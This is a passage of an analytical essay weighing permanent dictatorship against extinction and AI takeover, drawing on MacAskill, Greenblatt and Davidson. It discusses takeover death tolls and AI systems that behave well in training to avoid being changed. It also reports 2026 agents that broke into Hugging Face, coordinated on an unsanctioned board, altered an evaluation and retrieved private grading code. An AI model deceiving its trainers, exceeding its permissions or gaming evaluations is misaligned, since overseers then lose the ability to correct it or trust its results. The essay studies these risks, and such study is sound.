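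1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives this AGI the power to do so, for example by making every police and military robot obey the constitution and look out for attempts to build disloyal robots.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. As its working AI systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the original goals.

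The fourth step would solve the succession problem. Khrushchev and Gorbachev could change course because nobody could bring back the founders to overrule them. MacAskill compares the method to letting the US Supreme Court ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant.

A ruler might also stay in power personally. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the government, the police and the army with copies. The regime could also design its subjects, most of whom might be digital, to endorse their leader. Outside shocks might become rarer, because a civilisation that had already invented nearly everything would face few disruptive new technologies.

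A regime would not need all these tools at the start. Leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to develop the means of staying in power for another twenty, and then for another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A regime has some chance of lasting forever only if its risks of falling add up to a finite total over all time. Suppose it has a 10% chance of falling in the first period, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and so on. Its chance of never falling is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. If its chance of falling instead stayed at 1% a year, it would have about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years.

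The argument therefore depends on the regime continuing to get safer, which might not happen for several reasons. The first of the four steps requires the regime to align an AGI reliably with a complicated set of goals. If this fails, the AGI might overthrow the ruler, which would be an AI takeover. Even a successfully aligned AGI would preserve any mistakes in the constitution, including ones that might endanger the regime. The argument also assumes that a dominant power already exists, though MacAskill thinks that one is reasonably likely to arise in the decades after AGI and that single countries could use the same method at home.

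Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this may be the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on the blog Cold Takes, he called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said no in-depth technical report supported it. He cited some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. That paper's argument makes lasting lock-in a serious possibility, but nobody has ever used AGI to run a state, so any estimate of how long such a state would last is speculative.

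### What a tolerable dictatorship would waste

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes an "unrecoverable dystopia" as a world in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". The EA Forum entry on dystopia sets out Ord's three kinds, which differ in how many people want to live that way. In an undesired dystopia nobody does, but people cannot coordinate to end it. In a desired dystopia most people do, although the world has lost most of what matters. In an enforced dystopia only some people do, and they impose it on everyone else.

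A permanent tyranny is the standard example of an enforced dystopia. In passages that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord says the empires of Hitler and Stalin proved that a state can become a superpower while keeping extreme control over its people. He doubts that either had the means to create a truly lasting regime. Ord is unsure whether technology will favour rulers or rebels, since AI could make monitoring far more thorough, but encrypted messages and the internet help people resist.

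Ord's definition counts a world as a dystopia only if it has little or no value, so it does not show that a tolerable dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction. Showing that requires an argument that a future can be fairly pleasant and still lose almost all the value it could have had, which *Better Futures* provides. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people who live in freedom and without war, and argue that even this future might achieve only a small fraction of what was possible. For example, its civilisation might stay small when it could have filled a galaxy, or might treat its digital minds much worse than it should.

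They suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so a future that does very badly on one of them loses most of its value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five things matter, including freedom, and each is scored from 0 to 1. A comfortable dictatorship scores 0.05 for freedom and 0.9 for each of the others. If we average the scores, it has (0.05 + 4 × 0.9) ÷ 5 = 0.73 of the possible value. If we multiply them, it has 0.05 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.03. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about this dictatorship and still disagree about whether it loses 27% or 97% of the possible value, because one averages the scores and the other multiplies them.

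But multiplying also lowers the value of free futures. If all five scores are random, the average future achieves only about 3% of the possible value, whoever is in charge. MacAskill expects that if humanity survives, the future will on average be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. Suppose the free future is worth 10 and the dictatorship 3. The dictatorship then destroys 70% of the value people could have expected, which meets Greaves's 50% threshold for an existential catastrophe but not the 90% one. Someone who expects free people to achieve less should therefore think a dictatorship would take less away.

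MacAskill expects a dictator to do worse than a free society. Moral progress often depends on open debate, and a dictator never has to defend a moral view against anyone who disagrees. People with different values also lose the chance to make bargains that give each of them much of what they want. A dictator could reflect at length or give up power, but MacAskill thinks extensive reflection is less likely under a dictatorship and expects many dictators would want to entrench themselves.

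*Better Futures* measures the value of futures by comparing gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the better future and extinction is preferable to a guarantee of the worse one. So if the comfortable dictatorship is worth 3% of the best feasible future, it is worse than a 4% chance of that future and a 96% chance of extinction. Few people living comfortably under such a ruler would want anybody to take that gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious, and add that hoping for a gamble is different from having the right to impose it on others. Still, someone who finds the gamble absurd has good reason to doubt that a tolerable dictatorship is worth so little.

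Much of the supposed loss also consists of people who will never exist. On the total view in population ethics, which adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, a ruler who keeps humanity on one planet may forfeit billions of times more value than the planet contains. Someone who sees no value in creating more happy people will not count this as a loss. Cremer and Kemp also do not accept that falling short of a vast technological future is a catastrophe. But rejecting the total view doesn't necessarily make dictatorship better than extinction. Some people see no need to create happy lives but a strong reason not to create miserable ones. They would count the misery of a lasting tyranny's subjects heavily against it, but would not count the happy lives prevented by extinction as a loss.

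MacAskill and Moorhouse extend their argument beyond the total view. They argue that most plausible moral views are hard to satisfy, because these views also require things like diversity, the right treatment of digital minds or a correct understanding of well-being. But they consider only views that can compare any two futures, which they acknowledge is a very substantive assumption. It excludes views like that of Jaspers, who would not rank extinction against totalitarian rule.

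### Lives that might be worse than none

Caplan ends "The totalitarian threat" by suggesting that an eternity of totalitarianism would "perhaps" be worse than extinction, and quotes Orwell's description of a world where progress means ever more pain. Tucker Davey, a writer at the Future of Life Institute, wrote in an article carried by Annabaa (2020) that for totalitarianism to be worse than extinction, people would have to feel that they had no freedom, no privacy, no control over their own lives and no hope of escape.

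Past totalitarian states were brutal partly because they were trying to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. Caplan thinks only a small fraction of this brutality was needed to keep power. A ruler who could make people docile with drugs or genetic engineering would need much less of it, so the technologies that make a regime permanent may also make it less violent. MacAskill thinks a dictatorship after AGI need not be totalitarian, since a ruler doesn't need to spy on subjects who will never rebel. AI might also produce so much wealth that a ruler could make everyone comfortable at almost no personal cost.

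But rulers can be cruel without needing to be. MacAskill expects that people who seize world power would be more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and that some might torture their enemies for entertainment. Abundance gives such a ruler more power to be cruel as well as kind. A regime could also design its subjects to be content with very little, which would end their misery without giving them good lives. People who think well-being means getting what one wants will object to this less than people who think it also requires friendship, knowledge or growth.

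A common reply is that most people under tyranny want to go on living, which is some evidence that their lives are worth living, and outsiders should be slow to say otherwise. It is weaker evidence about a permanent regime, because people may endure a terrible life in the hope that it will improve, or out of love for their families or fear of death. Even if most lives are worth living, the future as a whole may still be worse than an empty world. Suppose 95% of subjects have lives one-fifth as good as a free life, and the ruler makes the other 5% as miserable as a free life is good. If happiness and misery count equally, the average is 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.14, so the regime is better than an empty world. If misery counts four times as much, the average is 0.19 − 0.20 = −0.01, so the empty world is slightly better.

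Four is within the range MacAskill considers reasonable, since he tentatively estimates that bad things should count 4 to 10 times as much as good ones. But the simple model in *Better Futures*, which multiplies factors between 0 and 1, cannot represent a future worse than nothing. A critical review, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, calls this a major mistake because it is easy to imagine humanity producing futures of negative value. MacAskill says his series deliberately concentrates on making good futures better, and that people should take the risk of enormous suffering seriously. Still, anyone who uses the model to rank dictatorships will rate the worst ones too highly.

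### Living at a ruler's mercy

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people ruled by a superintelligent AI would be unfree even if the AI were kind and used its power well, and the people were happy. He applies the same reasoning to benevolent human dictators.

Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom as non-domination. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. Under the more familiar idea of negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody actually stops them from doing what they want. A dog whose owner lets it roam the house has a lot of negative liberty, but the owner still dominates it because they can shut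 the door at any time.

Under this theory, a government can interfere with its citizens without being a tyranny. A democracy taxes and polices its citizens, but they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow calls the ability to overthrow a government the ultimate check on its power. Citizens of a free republic also pass what Pettit calls the "eyeball test", because they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Under a regime that nobody can ever remove, every subject has reason to please the ruler and to worry that the ruler's mood will change.

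Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to this argument that if we should want nothing to dominate us, we should also want God not to exist, since an all-powerful God could interfere in people's choices and nobody could resist. Anyone who would welcome a perfectly good God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. According to Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, Luck thinks having less freedom need not be bad if the agent who reduces it is trying to give people as much freedom as possible while keeping the power to interfere for the right reasons.

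Sparrow could answer that some people would prefer a universe without such a God. Luck's example may also do little to defend a human dictator. Luck's God knows everything and always does what is best, whereas a dictator may become cruel, go mad or hand power to someone worse. But if we object to domination because it may lead to abuse, we are making a weaker claim than Sparrow, who thinks people would be unfree even if the abuse never came.

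Even if Sparrow is right about this, his argument does not show that permanent domination is as bad as extinction. He is arguing against research that might create superintelligent AI, so he is comparing domination with people remaining free. He also accepts that there might be circumstances in which humanity should agree to become an AI's pet, and avoiding extinction is an obvious candidate.

Extinction also raises a difficulty for anyone who cares only about preventing domination, because it would achieve that aim completely. Extinction and permanent domination are equally bad only if the aim is for free people to exist, since both defeat it. Most people who value freedom also value other things, and the subjects of a kind ruler could still have friends, learn, make art and raise children. They would have a serious and lasting complaint against the ruler, but they would still have much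 that extinction would have taken from them.

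## Whether rule by an AI would be worse than rule by a human dictator

Ranking a human dictatorship against an AI takeover requires estimating how many people would survive the takeover and what the AI systems would do with the world afterward. A view about how dictatorship compares with extinction does not settle the question.

### How many people would survive

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. He expects that about half of the people now alive would die, and puts the chance of human extinction, defined as every human dying within 300 years because of the takeover, at about 25%. He counts some fates as death even if the body survives, such as an AI system rewiring someone's brain without consent so that they become a very different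 person. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

The estimate combines three ways in which a takeover could kill people:

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion by the AI systems | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the 15% |
| A wish to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the 4% |
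| The takeover itself, if expansion does not kill everyone | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The middle column adds up to a roughly 25% chance of human extinction. If humanity survives, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, so the average death toll is about half of all people (0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35%).

Most of the disagreement concerns industrial expansion. AI systems with complete control might build on such a scale that they boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for materials, killing people as a side effect unless the systems had some reason to protect them. Greenblatt thinks protecting people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach, so even a faint wish to keep people alive might be enough. He puts the chance of such a wish at about 85%, and the chance that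 it would still fail to save people at about 20%, for instance because rival AI systems were racing and none could risk a delay. That gives about a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a faint wish exists and is enough. The possibility of a stronger wish raises people's chances of survival somewhat.

MacAskill expects survivors for much the same reason. By his figures, present civilisation needs only about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and the species could live on far less. Some of the AI systems in charge might keep people alive out of nostalgia or scientific curiosity, or to honour a promise to human allies. He thinks that if humanity lost control to AI, it would more likely than not survive beyond 2100, perhaps with a probability of 80% or more.

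By these arguments the species might survive, but most people would hope for more than that. Greenblatt notes that an AI system with only a weak preference for preserving humans might keep them in a shelter while it destroyed the biosphere. A weak preference would also do little to prevent deaths during the takeover, when killing many people might make the AI more likely to win.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposing view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training gives AI systems strange goals that nobody chose, and that keeping people alive and well is almost never the best way to achieve such goals. An AI system that doesn't care about people would use the land, energy and matter they depend on for something else. Yudkowsky had earlier replied to the argument that sparing humanity would take only a tiny share of an AI system's resources,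 saying that this matters only if the system wants to spare people at all. He compared it to a man with $170 billion who won't give a stranger $77, although that is about as small a share of his fortune as the sunlight that reaches Earth is of the Sun's output.

One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted the structure of the argument but gave only a 10% to 15% chance that the AI systems would care even a little. The reader thought that training good enough to make them really care about people would probably also prevent a takeover, and that partly successful training would more likely produce an AI system that surrounds itself with crude simulated humans who praise its work. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12% lowers the chance that the AI systems care a little and that this is enough from 68% to about 10%.

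Nobody has observed a misaligned AI with complete power, so neither number is well grounded. Current models show some concern for people, so it seems too pessimistic to start by assuming that such an AI would have none. But an AI system that has just overthrown humanity is unusual, and its behaviour before the takeover may be a poor guide to what it does afterwards. Having many AI systems in charge would make it more likely that at least one cares about people, but also that at least one wants them dead or starts a race.

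The death toll matters more to someone who cares mainly about people alive today than to someone who cares mainly about the long-run future. The Khmer Rouge, one of the deadliest regimes in history relative to population, killed between a fifth and a quarter of Cambodia's people. If Greenblatt is right, an AI takeover would, on average, kill twice that share of the world's people. Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about the toll shouldn't change what most people do, since AI systems would control the future whether or not people survived, and would probably make it much worse than it could have been. Whether that loss would be greater than the loss under a dictator depends on how the AI systems' values compare with the dictator's.

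### Why the AI might have better values

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a 2025 Forethought essay, the researcher Tom Davidson challenges most people's assumption that a human ruler would at least share some human values. He starts by observing that people fall far short of their own moral standards, while the AI models of the time were patient, honest and kind by comparison.

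Davidson thinks this difference comes from how humans and AIs were shaped. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty, and people still get away with much of both because nobody can watch them constantly or read their thoughts. Developers spend much of a model's training rewarding it for being helpful, harmless and honest, and they can monitor its behaviour far more closely than any society monitors its members. He accepts that this may get harder as AI systems become superhuman, since developers may start rewarding systems for tricking them.

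Davidson also expects an AI ruler to be more competent than a human one. Whoever controls a world with very advanced technology will have to deal with dangerous inventions and threats from other powerful agents, and a single mistake could do enormous harm. He calls this "a very big deal", though he concedes that a human ruler who followed good AI advice could do just as well.

Davidson raises a serious objection to his own argument, that future models may learn differently. Text from the internet is running out, so companies may do most of the later training in automated environments, where a program rewards the model for finishing a task. This training could produce drives such as making progress every minute, using resources well and avoiding anything the task does not require. Those drives are useful in an engineer but would be a poor basis for running the universe. Davidson expects such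 AI systems to waste large parts of the future. He also expects them to create a lot of value by human standards, because they would keep some of the kindness they were trained to have.

### What a seizure of power reveals

We should compare the kind of person who would seize power with the kind of AI system that would, rather than the average person with the average AI system, because most people would never try to take over the world. Davidson illustrates this problem with a graph.

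Suppose we score values by human standards. Human scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. AI scores have a better mean, 0.5, but a spread of 2, because we know much less about what future AI systems will want. Suppose also that only those who score below −1 would seize power. For a group with mean μ and spread σ, the average score of those below a cutoff *c* is

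*μ − σ × φ(z) ÷ Φ(z), where z = (c − μ) ÷ σ*

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. For humans, z is −1, and the average is 0 − 1 × 0.242 ÷ 0.159, or about −1.5. For AI systems, z is −0.75, and the average is 0.5 − 2 × 0.301 ÷ 0.227, or about −2.2.

| | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the whole group | 0 | 0.5 |
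| Share that would seize power | 16% | 23% |
| Average score of those that would | −1.5 | −2.2 |

Although the AI systems are better on average, those that seize power are worse than the humans who do, because AI scores have a wider spread. If AI scores had a spread of 1, the AI systems that seize power would average about −1.4, slightly better than the humans who do.

Davidson doubts that AI values are so uncertain. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AI systems learn, so AI systems will probably have goals that people can at least recognise. He also points out that people differ greatly in how moral they are, and, like MacAskill, he expects those who try to rule the world to be unusually narcissistic or psychopathic. But he suggests that some of them do harm only to get ahead, and would have less reason to mistreat anyone once they had unlimited power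 and wealth.

His more fundamental objection is that the cutoff measures the wrong thing. An agent with admirable goals may seize power to achieve them. Most agents hold back because they respect limits, such as the law and other people's freedom. In an AI system, the closest equivalent is corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that the AI's corrigibility training had failed, but weaker evidence that it had bad values.

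Suppose instead that the 16% of humans and 23% of AI systems who seize power in the example are those with the least respect for limits. Let *r* be the correlation between respect for limits and good values. If both traits follow a bell curve, the average scores for good values among those who seize power are about −1.5*r* for humans and 0.5 − 2.7*r* for AI systems. When *r* is 1, we get the original result. When *r* is 0, seizing power is unrelated to values, so the AI systems keep their advantage of 0.5. The two groups are equal when *r* is about 0.44.

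The correlation could also differ between humans and AI systems. If it is 0.8 for humans, because those who grab power tend to be cruel and selfish, and 0.3 for AI systems, the averages are −1.2 for humans and −0.3 for AI systems, so the human is clearly worse. Davidson's case is strongest if corrigibility is hard to instil for reasons that don't apply to good values, as some alignment researchers believe, and weakest if one failure in training usually means the rest of the training has failed too. He concludes only that he is "leaning towards" AI takeover being less bad.

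### Whether good behaviour is evidence of good values

Davidson also posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the discussion site LessWrong, where the replies challenge most steps of its argument. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the argument holds if alignment turns out to be easy but not if it turns out to be hard. He thought that models trained mostly on conversation with people might well be easy to align, but did not expect companies to keep training them that way. When Davidson asked whether the difficulty of alignment changed only the probability of a takeover, Hubinger replied that it also changed how bad the AI's values would be after one.

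Another reader argued that today's AI systems act kindly because their makers instruct and train them to. On this view, "Claude" is a character played by an underlying system that can also play a villain if someone asks it to. Somebody replied that if an AI system plays a role in every relevant situation, the role is its identity. This reply works for ordinary situations, but ruling the world is unlike anything in a model's training, so a long record of good behaviour may not carry over.

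A related objection is that developers may be unable to tell good values from bad ones during training. A capable AI system with bad values would still behave well, to avoid being changed and act on its own goals later, so developers would reward it just as they would a system with good values. If so, the kindness Davidson observed is good evidence only about models too weak to plan this way, not about any model strong enough to take over.

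The dispute about alien values partly confuses wrong goals with unrecognisable ones, as the readers themselves noticed. Researchers have many examples of models that learned a different goal from the intended one. In a well-known case, a system meant to recognise tumours learned to recognise the measuring rulers that appeared in pictures of them. But a ruler is an ordinary human concept, so the example doesn't contradict Davidson's claim that an AI's goals will be recognisable. The critic conceded this, but still had an intuition that goals will become harder to understand as systems become more complex. Recognisable goals might not help much anyway, since a universe full of rulers would be worth no more than one full of meaningless shapes.

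Events in 2026 have made Davidson's premise about behaviour harder to accept without qualification. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI also disclosed that five agents had run commands on the company's own research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

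If 700 out of 1,200 people taking an exam had broken into another company, nobody would call the group humble and cooperative. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because agents running on the same model are more like one person making the same choice many times than like separate people. But an AI takeover would probably also involve many copies of one model.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, which looks much more like the drive for task success that Davidson feared from automated training than like malice. On his account, the attack is therefore strong evidence that current agents lack respect for limits, and so that a takeover is more likely than he may have hoped, but weaker evidence that a takeover would be cruel. It still suggests that systems trained to finish tasks may give too little weight to the damage they do along the way, which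 could easily include harm to people.

### Whether a dictator would need other people

A different reply to Davidson is that humanity would at least survive under a dictator, even a wicked one, because almost no one has human extinction as a goal. According to one reader, most of what people want once they are fed and safe involves other people, whether that is love or having everyone cower in fear, and a ruler could have neither if everyone else were dead.

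Another reader answered that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Past conquerors needed soldiers, workers and allies, so they had practical reasons to leave most people alive. If Hitler could have replaced everyone on Earth with whatever he preferred, he might have killed more than 95% of them. AI companions could also be funnier, more attractive and more loyal than human ones, which would remove a ruler's remaining reason to keep people around. The first reader guessed that most people would still want human company. Both positions are speculative, but a ruler who wanted to keep only a few people would still prevent extinction. However, a ruler who kept a small court and killed everyone else would harm people now alive almost as much as an AI system that killed everybody.

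Several readers thought that a human takeover would also be easier to recover from, since a human ruler can die or change their mind. Davidson objected that such a ruler would ask a superintelligent AI how to stay in power. His objection, like the earlier argument about lock-in, makes recovery much less certain but doesn't rule it out. A human who starts modifying their own brain may also stop being a useful example of human values.

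A dictator might also do limited damage because even cruel people rarely care what happens in distant galaxies. One reader imagined a future that is bad wherever the dictator can see it, somewhat better where messages take a long time to arrive, and good everywhere else. That future requires the dictator to let other people settle the distant places. Another reader disagreed and expected a true power-seeker to send machines to gather all the reachable matter, to postpone their own death for as long as physics allows. If most of the value of the future lies beyond Earth, whether the dictator would leave distant places alone matters far more than how they would treat the people nearby.

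It also matters which humans could seize power. One reader pointed out that if companies protect their AI models badly, the most powerful system will end up with someone able and willing to steal it, which selects for ruthlessness. If the models are secure, the candidates are more likely to be company executives or elected leaders, who may not be especially good people but are on average less alarming than thieves and spies.

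### Cruelty and eternal punishment

Davidson's strongest point may be that humans can want others to suffer, for many reasons, including revenge, sadism and the belief that the wicked deserve pain. An AI system with strange goals would kill people because they were in the way, but it would have no special reason to torture them.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how extreme ideologies could shape the far future, includes a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The researchers kept the answers of the 1,084 who met their quality standards. They asked how far people agreed that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". They also asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and what share of humanity deserves such pain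 forever.

Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan agreed with the statement about hell, chose "Forever" as the length of punishment and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19% to 25% did. When the researchers replaced the statement about hell with one in which respondents said they would create such a system themselves, the figures were 7% to 11% in the first three countries and 16% to 23% in the other three.

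There are good reasons to doubt that so many people would really do this. The researchers suspect that some respondents hurried through the survey and treated the question as a chance to say "boo" to evil people. Online respondents don't represent their countries, and translations may have changed the meaning. The data from Pakistan are especially weak, since only 13% of respondents there met the quality standards. Outside the United States and the United Kingdom, 51% to 57% agreed with the statement about hell when the researchers looked at that item alone, which means many people must have given inconsistent answers. The researchers also recruited British and American respondents through a different company from the others, which makes comparisons between countries unreliable.

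However, random clicking does not explain the whole result. Someone who answered at random would have a three-in-seven chance of agreeing with the statement about hell and a one-in-eleven chance of choosing "Forever", and would almost always put the share at 1% or more, so only about 4% of such people would meet all three conditions. The researchers also removed people whose shares of humanity deserving extremely happy lives and eternal pain added up to more than 110%, including anyone who dragged both sliders to the end. A stricter filter that left 748 people gave similar, though somewhat milder, results.

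Respondents who wanted to create hell tended to score higher on a test of sadism, with a correlation of 0.25, and on several measures of fanaticism, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.37. These correlations are modest but worrying, because sadists and fanatics may be more likely than other people to seize power. In a discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* on LessWrong, one commenter distinguished sadists and fanatics from "pure conquerors", who want power for its own sake. A pure conqueror has no reason to make anyone suffer forever and may be open to compromise.

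Few people who say they would build a hell would do it if they had to do the work and watch the results. But a ruler with a powerful enough AI might only have to state a wish, which takes little more effort than answering a survey. Even a small chance that a dictator would do this could dominate the comparison. Suppose that a free future is worth 100, extinction 0, the world of an ordinary dictator 40 and a world with a permanent hell −1,000. If a dictator has a 4% chance of building the hell, the expected value is 0.96 × 40 + 0.04 × (−1,000), or −1.6. Someone who agrees with Soares that misaligned AI would leave a future worth roughly nothing should then rank the dictator slightly below the AI, even though there is a 96% chance that the dictator would be much better.

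AI systems might cause extreme suffering too. Greenblatt considers it possible but unlikely that an AI system would harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them. An AI system with almost the right values could also be worse than one with no interest in people, since it might keep them alive in conditions they would hate. So a future ruled by an AI may not be worth zero on average either. Terrible outcomes have a small probability under either an AI or a human dictator, and the comparison depends on which probability is larger, which nobody knows.

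### Giving power away willingly

People might also hand power to AI systems voluntarily. In November 2026, several leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether anyone should. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show AI drives more safely than people, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths, and they think the same will be true of medicine and disaster prevention.

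Mills also listed past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in a February interview that people will really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." But Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote without naming Anthropic that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should have agency over the future.

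Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or safety would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished letting AI govern people from letting it carry out particular tasks. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026). Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders of the company.

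Under Amodei's distinction, a person can consistently favour AI surgeons and oppose AI presidents. The distinction becomes harder to maintain as AI takes on more tasks. If AI systems carry out most research, run the economy and operate the weapons, elected leaders may have little left to decide, which is the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Some of the apparent disagreement between the companies may therefore be about how many tasks people can delegate before they have given up governing.

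Support for a handover also doesn't always mean that people want one. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that there is a "silent consensus" that AI will take over the running of society, which people share because it seems inevitable to them. He urged the audience to reject it. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an employee of a large AI company says that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI is not his preferred outcome, but is still much better than everyone dying. He compares only these two outcomes, so it's unclear whether he would also prefer a benevolent AI to a human dictator, or to a world in which nobody builds superintelligent AI. Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, estimated that 30% to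 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but nobody seems to have surveyed the community about it.

For Davidson's argument, it matters whether an AI system seizes power or people hand it over willingly. A system that seizes power has shown that it lacks respect for limits, and perhaps that its values are bad, while one that accepts power when people offer it has shown neither. In the invented example, the average AI system scores 0.5 while those that seize power average −2.2, so people who handed the world to a system picked at random should expect much better values than if a system had taken it by force. In practice, people would choose the system that seemed wisest and kindest, which helps if appearances are a good guide to values but could favour the best deceiver if they aren't.

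It is also unclear whose consent would count. If the leaders of one company or country gave their AI system control of the world, everyone else would experience it as a takeover. Later generations could not consent even if the whole world voted. On Sparrow's account of freedom, people who could never take the power back would be unfree even if their ancestors had given it up willingly.

A reader replying to Davidson's essay on LessWrong suggested that an AI "guardian" serve as a branch of a new world government for a fixed term, after which people could renew its mandate, elect a different model or end the arrangement. Another reader saw an advantage in appointing a model that no longer changes, since power could not corrupt it over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, is much less hopeful about such schemes. He thinks every alternative to a handover that he knows of is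 either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. A fixed term protects people only if the guardian leaves when the term ends, and a superintelligent guardian could probably stay.

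## How a ranking turns into a choice of strategy

Suppose a democracy must decide whether to race an autocratic rival to superintelligent AI or slow down to spend longer on safety. Slowing down makes an AI takeover less likely, but gives the rival a better chance of winning and ruling the world permanently. The right choice depends on how much each strategy changes the two risks and on how bad each disaster would be.

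### A model with three outcomes

Let a free human future be worth 1 and an empty world 0. On this scale, the rival's permanent autocracy is worth *a* and an AI takeover is worth *t*. If P(A) and P(T) are the chances of autocracy and takeover, the expected value of a strategy is

*1 − P(A) × (1 − a) − P(T) × (1 − t)*

The terms 1 − *a* and 1 − *t* are the losses when autocracy or takeover replaces a free future. Suppose slowing down cuts the chance of takeover by *dT* and raises the chance of autocracy by *dA*. It then saves *dT*(1 − *t*) and costs *dA*(1 − *a*), so slowing is better when

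*dT(1 − t) > dA(1 − a)*

or, after rearranging (as long as autocracy is worse than freedom),

*(1 − t) ÷ (1 − a) > dA ÷ dT*

The left side is the trade-off ratio of a person with these values. The right side is the number of points of autocracy risk that slowing down would add for each point of takeover risk it removes.

Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Strategy | AI takeover | Rival's autocracy | Free future |
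|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Slowing down | 12% | 20% | 68% |

Suppose also that a takeover would leave nothing of value, so *t* = 0. For someone who puts *a* at 0.4, racing is worth 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.77 and slowing is worth 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.76, so racing is slightly better. For someone who puts *a* at 0.6, racing is worth 0.78 and slowing is worth 0.80, so slowing is better.

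These two people agree on every probability and rank the outcomes in the same order. They differ only over how much worse each outcome is than the one above it, like the two officials who disagreed about the guarded state project.

The two strategies are equally good when 0.08 = 0.15 × (1 − *a*), which gives *a* = 0.47. People can check whether their own *a* is higher or lower by imagining a choice between the autocracy for certain and a gamble with a 47% chance of a free future and a 53% chance of a takeover that leaves nothing. For anyone who prefers the certain autocracy, *a* is above 0.47 and slowing down is the better strategy.

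People can accept the argument for racing, like Hook's case for nuclear deterrence, without thinking that the enemy's victory would be worse than death. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare the AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. Officials who accept that risk could still think AI takeover would be worse than the enemy's victory.

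### When the order is enough

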